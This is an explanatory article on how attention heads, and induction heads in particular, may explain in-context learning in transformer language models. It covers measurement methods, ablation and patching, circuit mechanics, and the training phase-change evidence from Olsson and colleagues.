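# Attention heads as explanations of in-context learning in large language models

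## What is in-context learning, and what does an attention head do?

In-context learning occurs when material in the prompt improves a language model's predictions without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the text "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". The two finished pairs are demonstrations of a task, the unfinished "Egypt:" is the query, and the whole string is a few-shot prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the ability widely known. Its few-shot tests typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, and accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included demonstrations than when it did not.

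In machine learning, "learning" ordinarily means changing the weights. The training procedure adjusts each weight to reduce the system's error. When a finished model reads a prompt, its weights stay frozen, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and most architectures have no long-term memory that the model could edit. The fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt presumably appeared many times in the training data, so the prompt does not have to supply it. But the prompt does have to specify the task, since the word "Egypt" alone could equally call for a language, a river or a neighbouring country. The network must infer the relation from the pairs in the prompt and apply it to a country that is not among them, all without changing its weights. The question is which parts of the network do this, and how.

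Demonstrations also carry information besides the relation itself. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that giving demonstrations random labels barely reduced the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. On such tasks the examples seem to help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Tasks like naming capitals depend more on correct pairs. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and English-to-French translation, using only queries that the model answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations. Accuracy on these queries was 39.1% when the answers were shuffled among the demonstrations and 5.5% with no demonstrations. Mismatched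 examples therefore recover a good part of the performance, and correct pairing accounts for the rest.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and the choice affects which parts of a model appear to matter. One measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of queries a model answers correctly after a handful of demonstrations. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) puts ten demonstrations before each query and averages accuracy over 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

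The other measure, the token-loss difference, needs no tasks at all. It rests on the observation that a model predicts later parts of a text better than earlier parts, because it has more to go on. The loss at position $t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stood there, so a lower loss means a better prediction:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

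$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of one in eight at position 50 and one in four at position 500. The loss then falls from log 8 to log 4, a difference of about 0.69. Researchers average this difference over many texts, and a higher average means that the model gains more from context.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, based their argument on this measure with the opposite sign. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and called the result the in-context learning score. They describe the two positions as somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token lies near the end of a 512-token context, and the first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type. They preferred the measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but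 accepted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the name "token-loss difference" to end the confusion with few-shot accuracy.

Neither number covers everything that people call in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) counts picking up an unfamiliar language from the prompt as another case. Olsson and colleagues expected their general measure to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt disabled different groups of heads and showed that the two do not always change together.

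Because ordinary text repeats itself, a model that becomes better at copying can raise its token-loss difference a good deal without becoming any better at naming capitals. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took 41.7 billion tokens of training text and marked every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. These made up 31.7% of the total, and a model can often predict them correctly by copying what followed last time. Some recent work, such as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), reports the two quantities separately.

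Few-shot tasks also differ in whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the model should pick out "pen", the first word of the last list. In an abstractive task, such as the one with Egypt and Cairo, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

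In practice, some of what looks like abstractive skill is copying. When a task has only a few possible answers, the correct one often appears in the demonstrations by chance, and a model can score by repeating labels it has just seen. In an ordinarily trained model with one billion parameters, average accuracy over 34 nominally abstractive tasks was 20.6%, but only 15.1% when Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the demonstrations. A study that does not control for this may overstate how much copying heads contribute to abstractive skill.

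### How a transformer processes a prompt

The models in question are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Heads and MLPs do not replace the vectors. They compute something from them and add the result, so that each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, and leaving out normalisation steps, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

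$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the model turns them into probabilities for the next token.

An MLP applies the same transformation to each position separately. At the colon after "Egypt", it can use whatever the residual stream holds there, but it has no access to the position of "Athens". Only attention heads move information between positions. The demonstrations come before the answer, so heads have to carry their content forward. This makes heads natural candidates for explaining in-context learning, and it is why Todd and colleagues searched only among them. It doesn't mean that heads do all the computation. *Understanding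 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. For example, a head might carry forward the information that the task is about capitals, while an MLP supplies "Cairo".

A single head works as follows. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

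$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query vector at the current position describes what the head is after, and the key vectors describe what each position has to offer. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query in a few-shot prompt.) The head takes the dot product of its current query vector with the key vector of every position up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of $d$, the length of these vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

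$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 2 and 0, for example, they receive weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, which converts the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

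Many newer models vary this classical form, for instance by letting several heads share key and value vectors. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, 448 in all, and the largest model that Todd and colleagues studied, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, has 5,120. To explain in-context learning by attention heads is to claim that a small, identifiable subset of them carries it out.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

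Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote these equations in a way that most later work has adopted. Two of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, affect only the attention weights, and they do so only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit (for query and key). It decides which positions the head attends to. The other two matrices act only through the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit (for output and value), which decides what the head writes once it attends to a position. The output then takes a compact form:

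$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to output for the token it attends to, and this can cause a peculiar kind of error. In transformers with a single layer of attention and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit acts only on "keep" and has no information about which preposition attended to it, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A plot of the head's attention weights shows only where it attends, so understanding what the head does also requires knowing how the attended token changes the output.

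In the first layer, $x_j$ contains little more than the token at position $j$, so a head can select positions only by their token or their place in the sequence. In later layers, $x_j$ also contains what earlier heads have written, so a head can select a position by, for example, the token before it. Induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it, depend on this information from earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

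### Ways to find out what a head contributes

Researchers can work out much of this from the weights of a small model without MLPs. In larger models, they mostly intervene while the model is running and observe the output.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a head's contribution. Zero ablation does this by replacing the head's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and the rest of the network was trained with the head active, so zeroing its output can put the model into states that never occur in normal use. A drop in accuracy may then reflect general disruption more than the loss of what the head computes.

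Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes the information that varies across those prompts and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. An average over country-capital prompts alone would still contain anything the head writes on every such prompt, perhaps including the fact that the task is to name capitals. Averaging over many tasks would dilute that information. Yin and Steinhardt average over all their tasks and report that their findings also hold under zero ablation.

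Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one component's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and need a location to complete them, so patching components that handle only those aspects will have no effect.

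For few-shot tasks, patching experiments usually compare a run with intact demonstrations to one with scrambled answers. Patching a head's output from the intact run into the scrambled one, called denoising, tests whether the head can restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, called noising, tests whether the behaviour survives without the head's normal output. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

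Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes to a token's logit, without changing the model. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of that sum with a fixed vector $r_y$. If one ignores or freezes the final normalisation, the logit therefore splits into one term per component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out the method in this form. The term for a single head is $r_y \cdot a_{\ell j}$, which is positive if the head directly raises the logit of $y$ and negative if it lowers it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid, and describes a head that lowers a digit's logit when the digit is already in a column and raises it when the digit is absent. The method measures only direct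 effects, so a head that acts through a later head or MLP may score close to zero and still be indispensable.

### What an explanation by heads should show

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model's inner workings on five dimensions: whether importance scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use it. For the claim that certain heads produce in-context learning, most of this amounts to four requirements.

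If the heads drive few-shot accuracy, they should be necessary for it, meaning that ablating them should lower accuracy more than ablating the same number of other heads. The comparison matters because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) includes it in its measure of necessity, which takes the accuracy left after a random ablation of matching size and type, subtracts the accuracy left after the ablation of interest, and divides the difference by the accuracy of the untouched model.

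Even a clear ablation result can mislead, because a component that is necessary for naming capitals may be necessary for nearly every other task too. Across six tasks and five models, researchers selected the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each task. Ablating a task's own set reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets selected for other tasks. With a different selection method, the difference was 5.4 points.

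The heads should also be sufficient for the behaviour, which is a separate requirement because neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. In the weak sense, heads are sufficient if restoring their normal output brings back the correct answer in a prompt with scrambled demonstrations. In the strict sense, they are sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour when everything outside the proposed set runs on corrupted input.

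Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output repairs a corrupted run, so the neuron is sufficient, but disrupting the head breaks a clean run, so the head is necessary. An experimenter who only restored components would miss the head. If two heads were interchangeable, an experimenter who only disrupted components one at a time would miss both, because disrupting either one alone changes nothing. Proposed explanations are rarely both fully sufficient and fully necessary. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, meaning a set of connected components proposed as the cause of a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour.

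An explanation of how an attention head works has to describe what its QK circuit responds to, what its OV circuit writes, and what later components do with that output, in enough detail to predict the head's behaviour on new input. A list of important heads does not do this. Elhage and colleagues came close to such an explanation for models with one or two layers and no MLPs, but they reported much less success in understanding MLPs, which every model of practical interest contains.

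Finally, the account should hold across tasks and models. A patching experiment supports conclusions only about the prompts it used, so a result on capitals may not extend to translation, or a result on extractive tasks to abstractive ones. The models tested also differ. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, while Todd and colleagues used models with 6 to 70 billion. Generality across tasks can look much like the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found, since in both cases the same heads matter for many tasks. A control without demonstrations distinguishes the two. Heads that serve in-context learning should matter much more when the model has to infer the task from its examples than when it can answer without them.

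## How does an induction head copy a pattern it has seen once?

An induction head continues a sequence that has started to repeat. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head raises the probability of B:

$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues later proposed them as the main source of in-context learning. The name refers to the inductive inference that what followed a token last time will probably follow it again. This inference can fail, as in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter" and models with induction heads wrongly predict the "D" of "Dursley" instead of "Potter".

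Heads in one-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were significantly engaged in copying. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, given statistics learned in training. For example, after the word fragment "R", a head may attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". An induction head instead uses what actually followed the current token earlier in the text, so it doesn't depend on learned statistics about which tokens usually go together. The researchers tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

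### The circuit, step by step

At the second A, the head has to attend to B. But the vector for B initially contains nothing about A, so a key vector computed from it cannot contain the information that A came before. A head in an earlier layer has to supply this information.

This is the previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes a copy of that token into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold the position's own token. Each position then carries a label naming its predecessor. Write $t_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, meaning its initial vector, and $P$ for the OV circuit of the previous-token head. Leaving out everything else in the model, the residual stream after this step is

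$$x_j = t_j + P\,t_{j-1}$$

The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query vector from the current token and its key vectors from the labels. Apart from scaling, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, P\, t_{j-1}$$

The attention score for position $j$ is high when the token before $j$ matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the key matrix $W_K$ of one head acts on another head's output.

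The OV circuit then copies B, the token at the attended position, to the output by raising its logit. The matching depends only on the label, but the identity of B determines what the head writes.

### A worked example

In a small example, a model reads the sequence A B C A and has a vocabulary of just these three tokens, represented by the one-hot vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The residual stream at each position holds six numbers, three for the token itself and three for a label that records the previous token. After the previous-token head runs, position 2 holds (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), meaning "B, preceded by A".

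Suppose a matching label gives a score of 5 and anything else gives 0. At the final A, the softmax turns the scores into these attention weights:

| Position | Token | Label | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$. Suppose the OV circuit copies with a strength of 4, so that each token's logit is four times the attention it receives. B gets a logit of 3.92, A gets 0.05 from its two positions together, and C gets 0.03. A second softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 96% for B and 2% each for A and C, even though the pair has occurred only once before.

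One-hot vectors allow only exact matches, because the dot product of two different tokens is zero. In a trained model, related tokens can have overlapping vectors. If the text began with a token similar to A, with a dot product of 0.8 between them, the score at position 2 would be 4. The attention on B would be $e^4/(e^4+3) \approx 0.95$, only slightly less than before. The same circuit could therefore complete patterns that resemble earlier ones without repeating them exactly, and some heads in large models seem to match tokens by meaning in this way.

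However, the task is easy with only four tokens. Among 500 positions, a single match with a score of 5 would receive only 23% of the attention, because the small weights on the other 499 add up. The head would need a score of about 10 to get back to 98%. A partial match with four-fifths of that score would then receive 87%.

The text may also contain several matches, or none. If B followed A once and C followed it once, both positions get the same score and the head divides its attention between them. Its output can therefore reflect how often each token followed A. If A is new, every score in the toy example is zero and the attention spreads evenly. When there was no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attended to a special token at the start of the text and had almost no effect on the output.

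### Do trained models work this way?

If this account is right, the matrix that compares the current token with the labels should give high scores to identical tokens, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whatever token it receives. A matrix that maps vectors roughly onto themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for strong K-composition, which could equally have come with negative eigenvalues. They caution that positive eigenvalues indicate copying only on average, since such a matrix can still lower the logits of some tokens.

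The real circuit was also more complicated than the minimal one. After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software behind their composition diagram. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, which suggests they match on more than one preceding token.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account by replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. He compared the resulting change in loss with the damage from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, leaving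 about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

An experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also confirms this division of labour, using models trained to label an item from examples in the prompt. Researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads therefore mattered only through their effect on the second layer, which direct logit attribution would have missed.

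### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer can select positions only by their token or place, so its score for B cannot depend on the token before B. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their task requires the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there is none. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision to solve the task on inputs of length $n$, it must satisfy

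$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

To copy a pattern this way, a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof imagines two people. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. If Alice may send a single message, it must contain at least $k$ bits, since Bob might want any of them. Now they build a sequence in which a marker from Bob precedes each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. With three bits, of which Bob wants the second, it reads

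$$0,\ f_1,\ ?,\ f_2,\ 0,\ f_3,\ ?$$

A model that solves the induction task must output $f_2$ at the end. If it has only one layer, the attention score between the final question mark and each of Alice's bits does not depend on Bob's markers. Alice can therefore compute her share of each head's output alone and send Bob the weighted average of her value vectors and their total weight. This takes $hmp$ bits across all heads, up to a constant factor. Bob adds his own share and computes the answer. Because the message must contain $k$ bits, $hmp$ has to grow with $k$, and hence with the length of the sequence. The argument does not apply to a two-layer model, because a previous-token head in the first layer can copy Bob's markers into the positions of Alice's bits before a head in the second layer computes its attention.

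The limit concerns efficiency and doesn't by itself explain why trained one-layer models lack induction heads. Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens. The number of heads times the dimension exceeds 9,000, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution at that context length. The evidence that training fails to find one comes from experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and others, who struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

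Similar arguments apply to other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a one-layer transformer cannot recognise correctly nested brackets unless its size grows with the input. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough for induction, even when the match must cover several preceding tokens.

All this applies to ordinary transformers. Olsson and colleagues also built a variant in which each head can blend the key vector of a position with that of the position before:

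$$k'_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate mixing weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This mixing puts information about the previous token directly into the key, so a head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it.

### A second route through positions

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In the sequence A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from position 4 to position 1, which holds the same token, and copies the position, "1", into the residual stream at position 4. The induction head's query vector shifts this to "2", so the head attends to position 2 and copies B.

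An induction head can use Q-composition, in which its query matrix $W_Q$ reads what an earlier head wrote. Shifting from position $j$ to $j+1$ is simple if the model encodes positions as waves. If the pair $(\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$ represents position $j$, rotating it by the angle $\omega$ gives the representation of $j+1$, and a matrix can perform this rotation.

K-composition labels every position in advance with the token before it, while Q-composition finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and then moves one position forward. Both need two layers. Q-composition is unavailable in models that keep position out of the residual stream, including those that use the popular rotary method, which adds position only when a head computes its attention.

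### Two tests and a score

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour and models with MLPs are hard to analyse from their weights. A head must show both *prefix matching*, where it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and *copying*, where its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that a head can't pass by attending to words that often occur together.

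Researchers usually measure prefix matching with the induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, take a sequence of $N$ tokens, repeat it once, and average the attention from each token in the second copy to the successor of its first occurrence:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

For the sequence A B C A B C, this is the average of $A_{4,2}$ and $A_{5,3}$. The toy head above would score about 0.98.

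The score is continuous, so researchers must choose a cut-off or a number of top-ranked heads. Olsson and colleagues describe a subset of heads that clearly stands out from the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Bajaj and colleagues, who used 1,000 tokens and found that most heads scored close to their model's average. Those averages ranged from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B.

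The top-ranked heads do matter for copying. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 words in random order, then repeated one from the middle and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this probability was 4.3% with only the top-scoring head ablated and 1.4% with the top 100 ablated. In Qwen it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. Llama-3.1-8B showed little preference for that word to begin with, so ablation could remove little. Ablating 100 random heads raised the probability in every model except base Gemma-2-9b. These probabilities are all far below the toy example's 96%, but in a real model one repeated word among 500 is weak evidence that the sequence is repeating, and many other components affect the prediction.

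A high induction score doesn't show that a head copies, because it measures only attention. Olsson and colleagues score copying by computing how much of a head's direct boost to the logits goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They suspect that later layers process its output further.

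Other heads attend to the token that followed the earlier match but lower its logit instead of raising it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls these anti-induction heads. Its main example is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which had the most negative induction effect of any head in the model. In the toy example, lowering the logit amounts to changing the copying strength from 4 to −4, which reduces the probability of B from 96% to about 1% without changing the attention weights. A researcher who selects heads by induction score alone may therefore include some that suppress repetition.

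### The weights of a minimal induction head

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied the circuit in a model that contained nothing else. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs to read a list of item-label pairs and give the label of a query item. They then rewrote the model's weight matrices so that each row and column corresponded to a particular token or position, either as originally embedded or as copied by one of the heads.

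In this form, each stage had one dominant block with a simple pattern. In the first layer, the entries just off the diagonal of the position block were large, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer, a diagonal matched the current token with the token that the first head had retrieved. A diagonal in the output matrix then passed on the token retrieved by the second head. These are the steps of the K-composition circuit, visible here in a trained model's weights.

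Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change the weights of a simplified version of the model in only 19 independent ways, regardless of its size. The simplified model stores each head's output in separate dimensions instead of adding it to what is already there. The proof also assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended up with the predicted structure.

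Only three of the 19 numbers became large. One controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, another how strongly the query matches the retrieved items, and the third how strongly the model outputs the retrieved label. The last two correspond to the 5 and the 4 in the worked example. The example doesn't include the first because it assumes a perfect previous-token head. When the researchers fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly faster.

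The three parts form in reverse order. The output weight grows first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which includes the correct label. This creates a training signal that improves the second layer's matching, which in turn creates a signal that sharpens the first layer's attention to the previous item. Muşat and colleagues proved that the whole process takes time proportional to the square of the number of pairs in the prompt. Their proof covers only the case where three numbers, one for each part, can change, all input vectors are at right angles to one another, and the query always repeats the last item.

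## Why were induction heads proposed as the main source of in-context learning?

Copying repeated text cannot by itself take a model from "Egypt:" to "Cairo" when "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless suggested in 2022 that induction heads might supply most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They had a looser kind of matching in mind, in which the head finds an earlier pair that resembles the current situation and completes the pattern by analogy:

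$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^* \approx A, \quad B^* \approx B$$

Suppose a prompt contains a French sentence and the beginning of its English translation, where A is the latest English word, A\* is its French counterpart, and B\* is the next French word. A head that matches A with A\* can attend to B\* and help the model predict B\*'s English translation, B. According to the hypothesis, the heads that copy literal sequences also do this more abstract matching, and the two behaviors together account for most in-context learning.

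Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, based on evidence they called preliminary and indirect. They distinguished this from the more modest claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, for which they had a much stronger case. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and used only a few examples of few-shot tasks in their argument.

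Olsson and colleagues thought the question mattered for safety because in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long prompt. Some researchers also feared that in-context learning might work by "mesa-optimisation", a hypothetical process in which a network develops its own optimisation algorithm, but Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this. They also hoped that studying one ability that appears abruptly in training would help researchers prepare for dangerous behaviour that might appear the same way.

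### Following 34 models through training

Elhage and colleagues had used the weights of small models without MLPs to explain how those models worked, but nobody could do this for large models. Olsson and colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence. They compare their approach to a neuroscientist studying a brain region by watching it develop and examining patients with injuries to it.

The researchers analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The "full-scale" models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40 layers. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one. They ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded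 the loss on each token.

In the small models they also ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total, because they repeated the procedure throughout training. The six models, with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, have 252 heads altogether, so ablating each head at 200 snapshots already takes 50,400 runs.

### The phase change

The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. Early in training, the token-loss difference (the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500) was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the correct token at position 500 typically receives about 1.5 times the probability of the correct token at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before the rise.

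In the same window, the induction scores of a few heads rose sharply in each model with more than one layer. Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change. It came a little earlier in the small models, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

The phase change also left a visible bump in the training loss curve. The loss briefly fell faster, while at all other points in training its decline kept slowing. The bump is notable because the loss is averaged over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it.

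To see in more detail how predictions changed, the researchers picked one token from each of the 10,000 texts and treated each snapshot's losses on these tokens as a vector. They projected the vectors of all snapshots onto the two directions in which they varied most. Each model traces a path in this projection as it trains, and every path except the one-layer model's turned sharply during the phase change.

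The loss on individual tokens changed as one would expect from a copying mechanism. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the loss dropped sharply on the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It rose on the first "Mrs Potter", where copying leads the model to wrongly predict another "Mrs Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in this window, and noted that one might naively credit induction heads with that share. Their rounded figures, a rise from 0.15 to 0.4, support a somewhat lower minimum of about 63%. For the share to exceed 75%, the starting value would have to be below 0.1.

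The larger difficulty, which Olsson and colleagues raised themselves, is that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could appear together because something else causes both. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to make heads in different layers work together through the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, but many other mechanisms might too, and these could supply part of the improvement. The timing would be the same whether induction heads produced all of the improvement or only some of it.

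The timing is also less precise than it appears. The researchers saved snapshots of the full-scale models each time the number of training steps doubled. The four smallest of these six models therefore have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls inside the window. The small models have more closely spaced snapshots, but their learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of their phase change. But Olsson and colleagues found no sign that a scheduled change in training settings caused the transition, and small models trained only on books went through it in the same way.

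Nor does the agreement between models of different sizes add as much as one might think. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads emerge depends on the number of sequences per batch, $B$, and the number of tokens per sequence, $C$:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

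Doubling the batch size therefore means that induction heads form after about 55% more tokens, and doubling the context length means about 30% more. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues trained all their models with the same context length and, for at least the first two billion tokens, about a million tokens per step. By this rule, their models should all have formed induction heads at about the same point. Any other change that depends on the number of tokens seen would have coincided with the heads' formation.

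### A measure that does not grow with size

The token-loss difference after the phase change was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues call this one of their stranger observations, and they checked whether it depended on the positions they had chosen. They compared the loss at the end of an 8,192-token context with the loss at various earlier positions, and the models again differed only slightly.

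Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but most of their advantage arises within the first ten tokens of a text, before the measure begins. After that, models of all sizes reduce their loss by a similar amount. Few-shot accuracy, however, rises steeply with model size, as tests of GPT-3 had shown. The measure must therefore miss much of what makes large models good at few-shot tasks.

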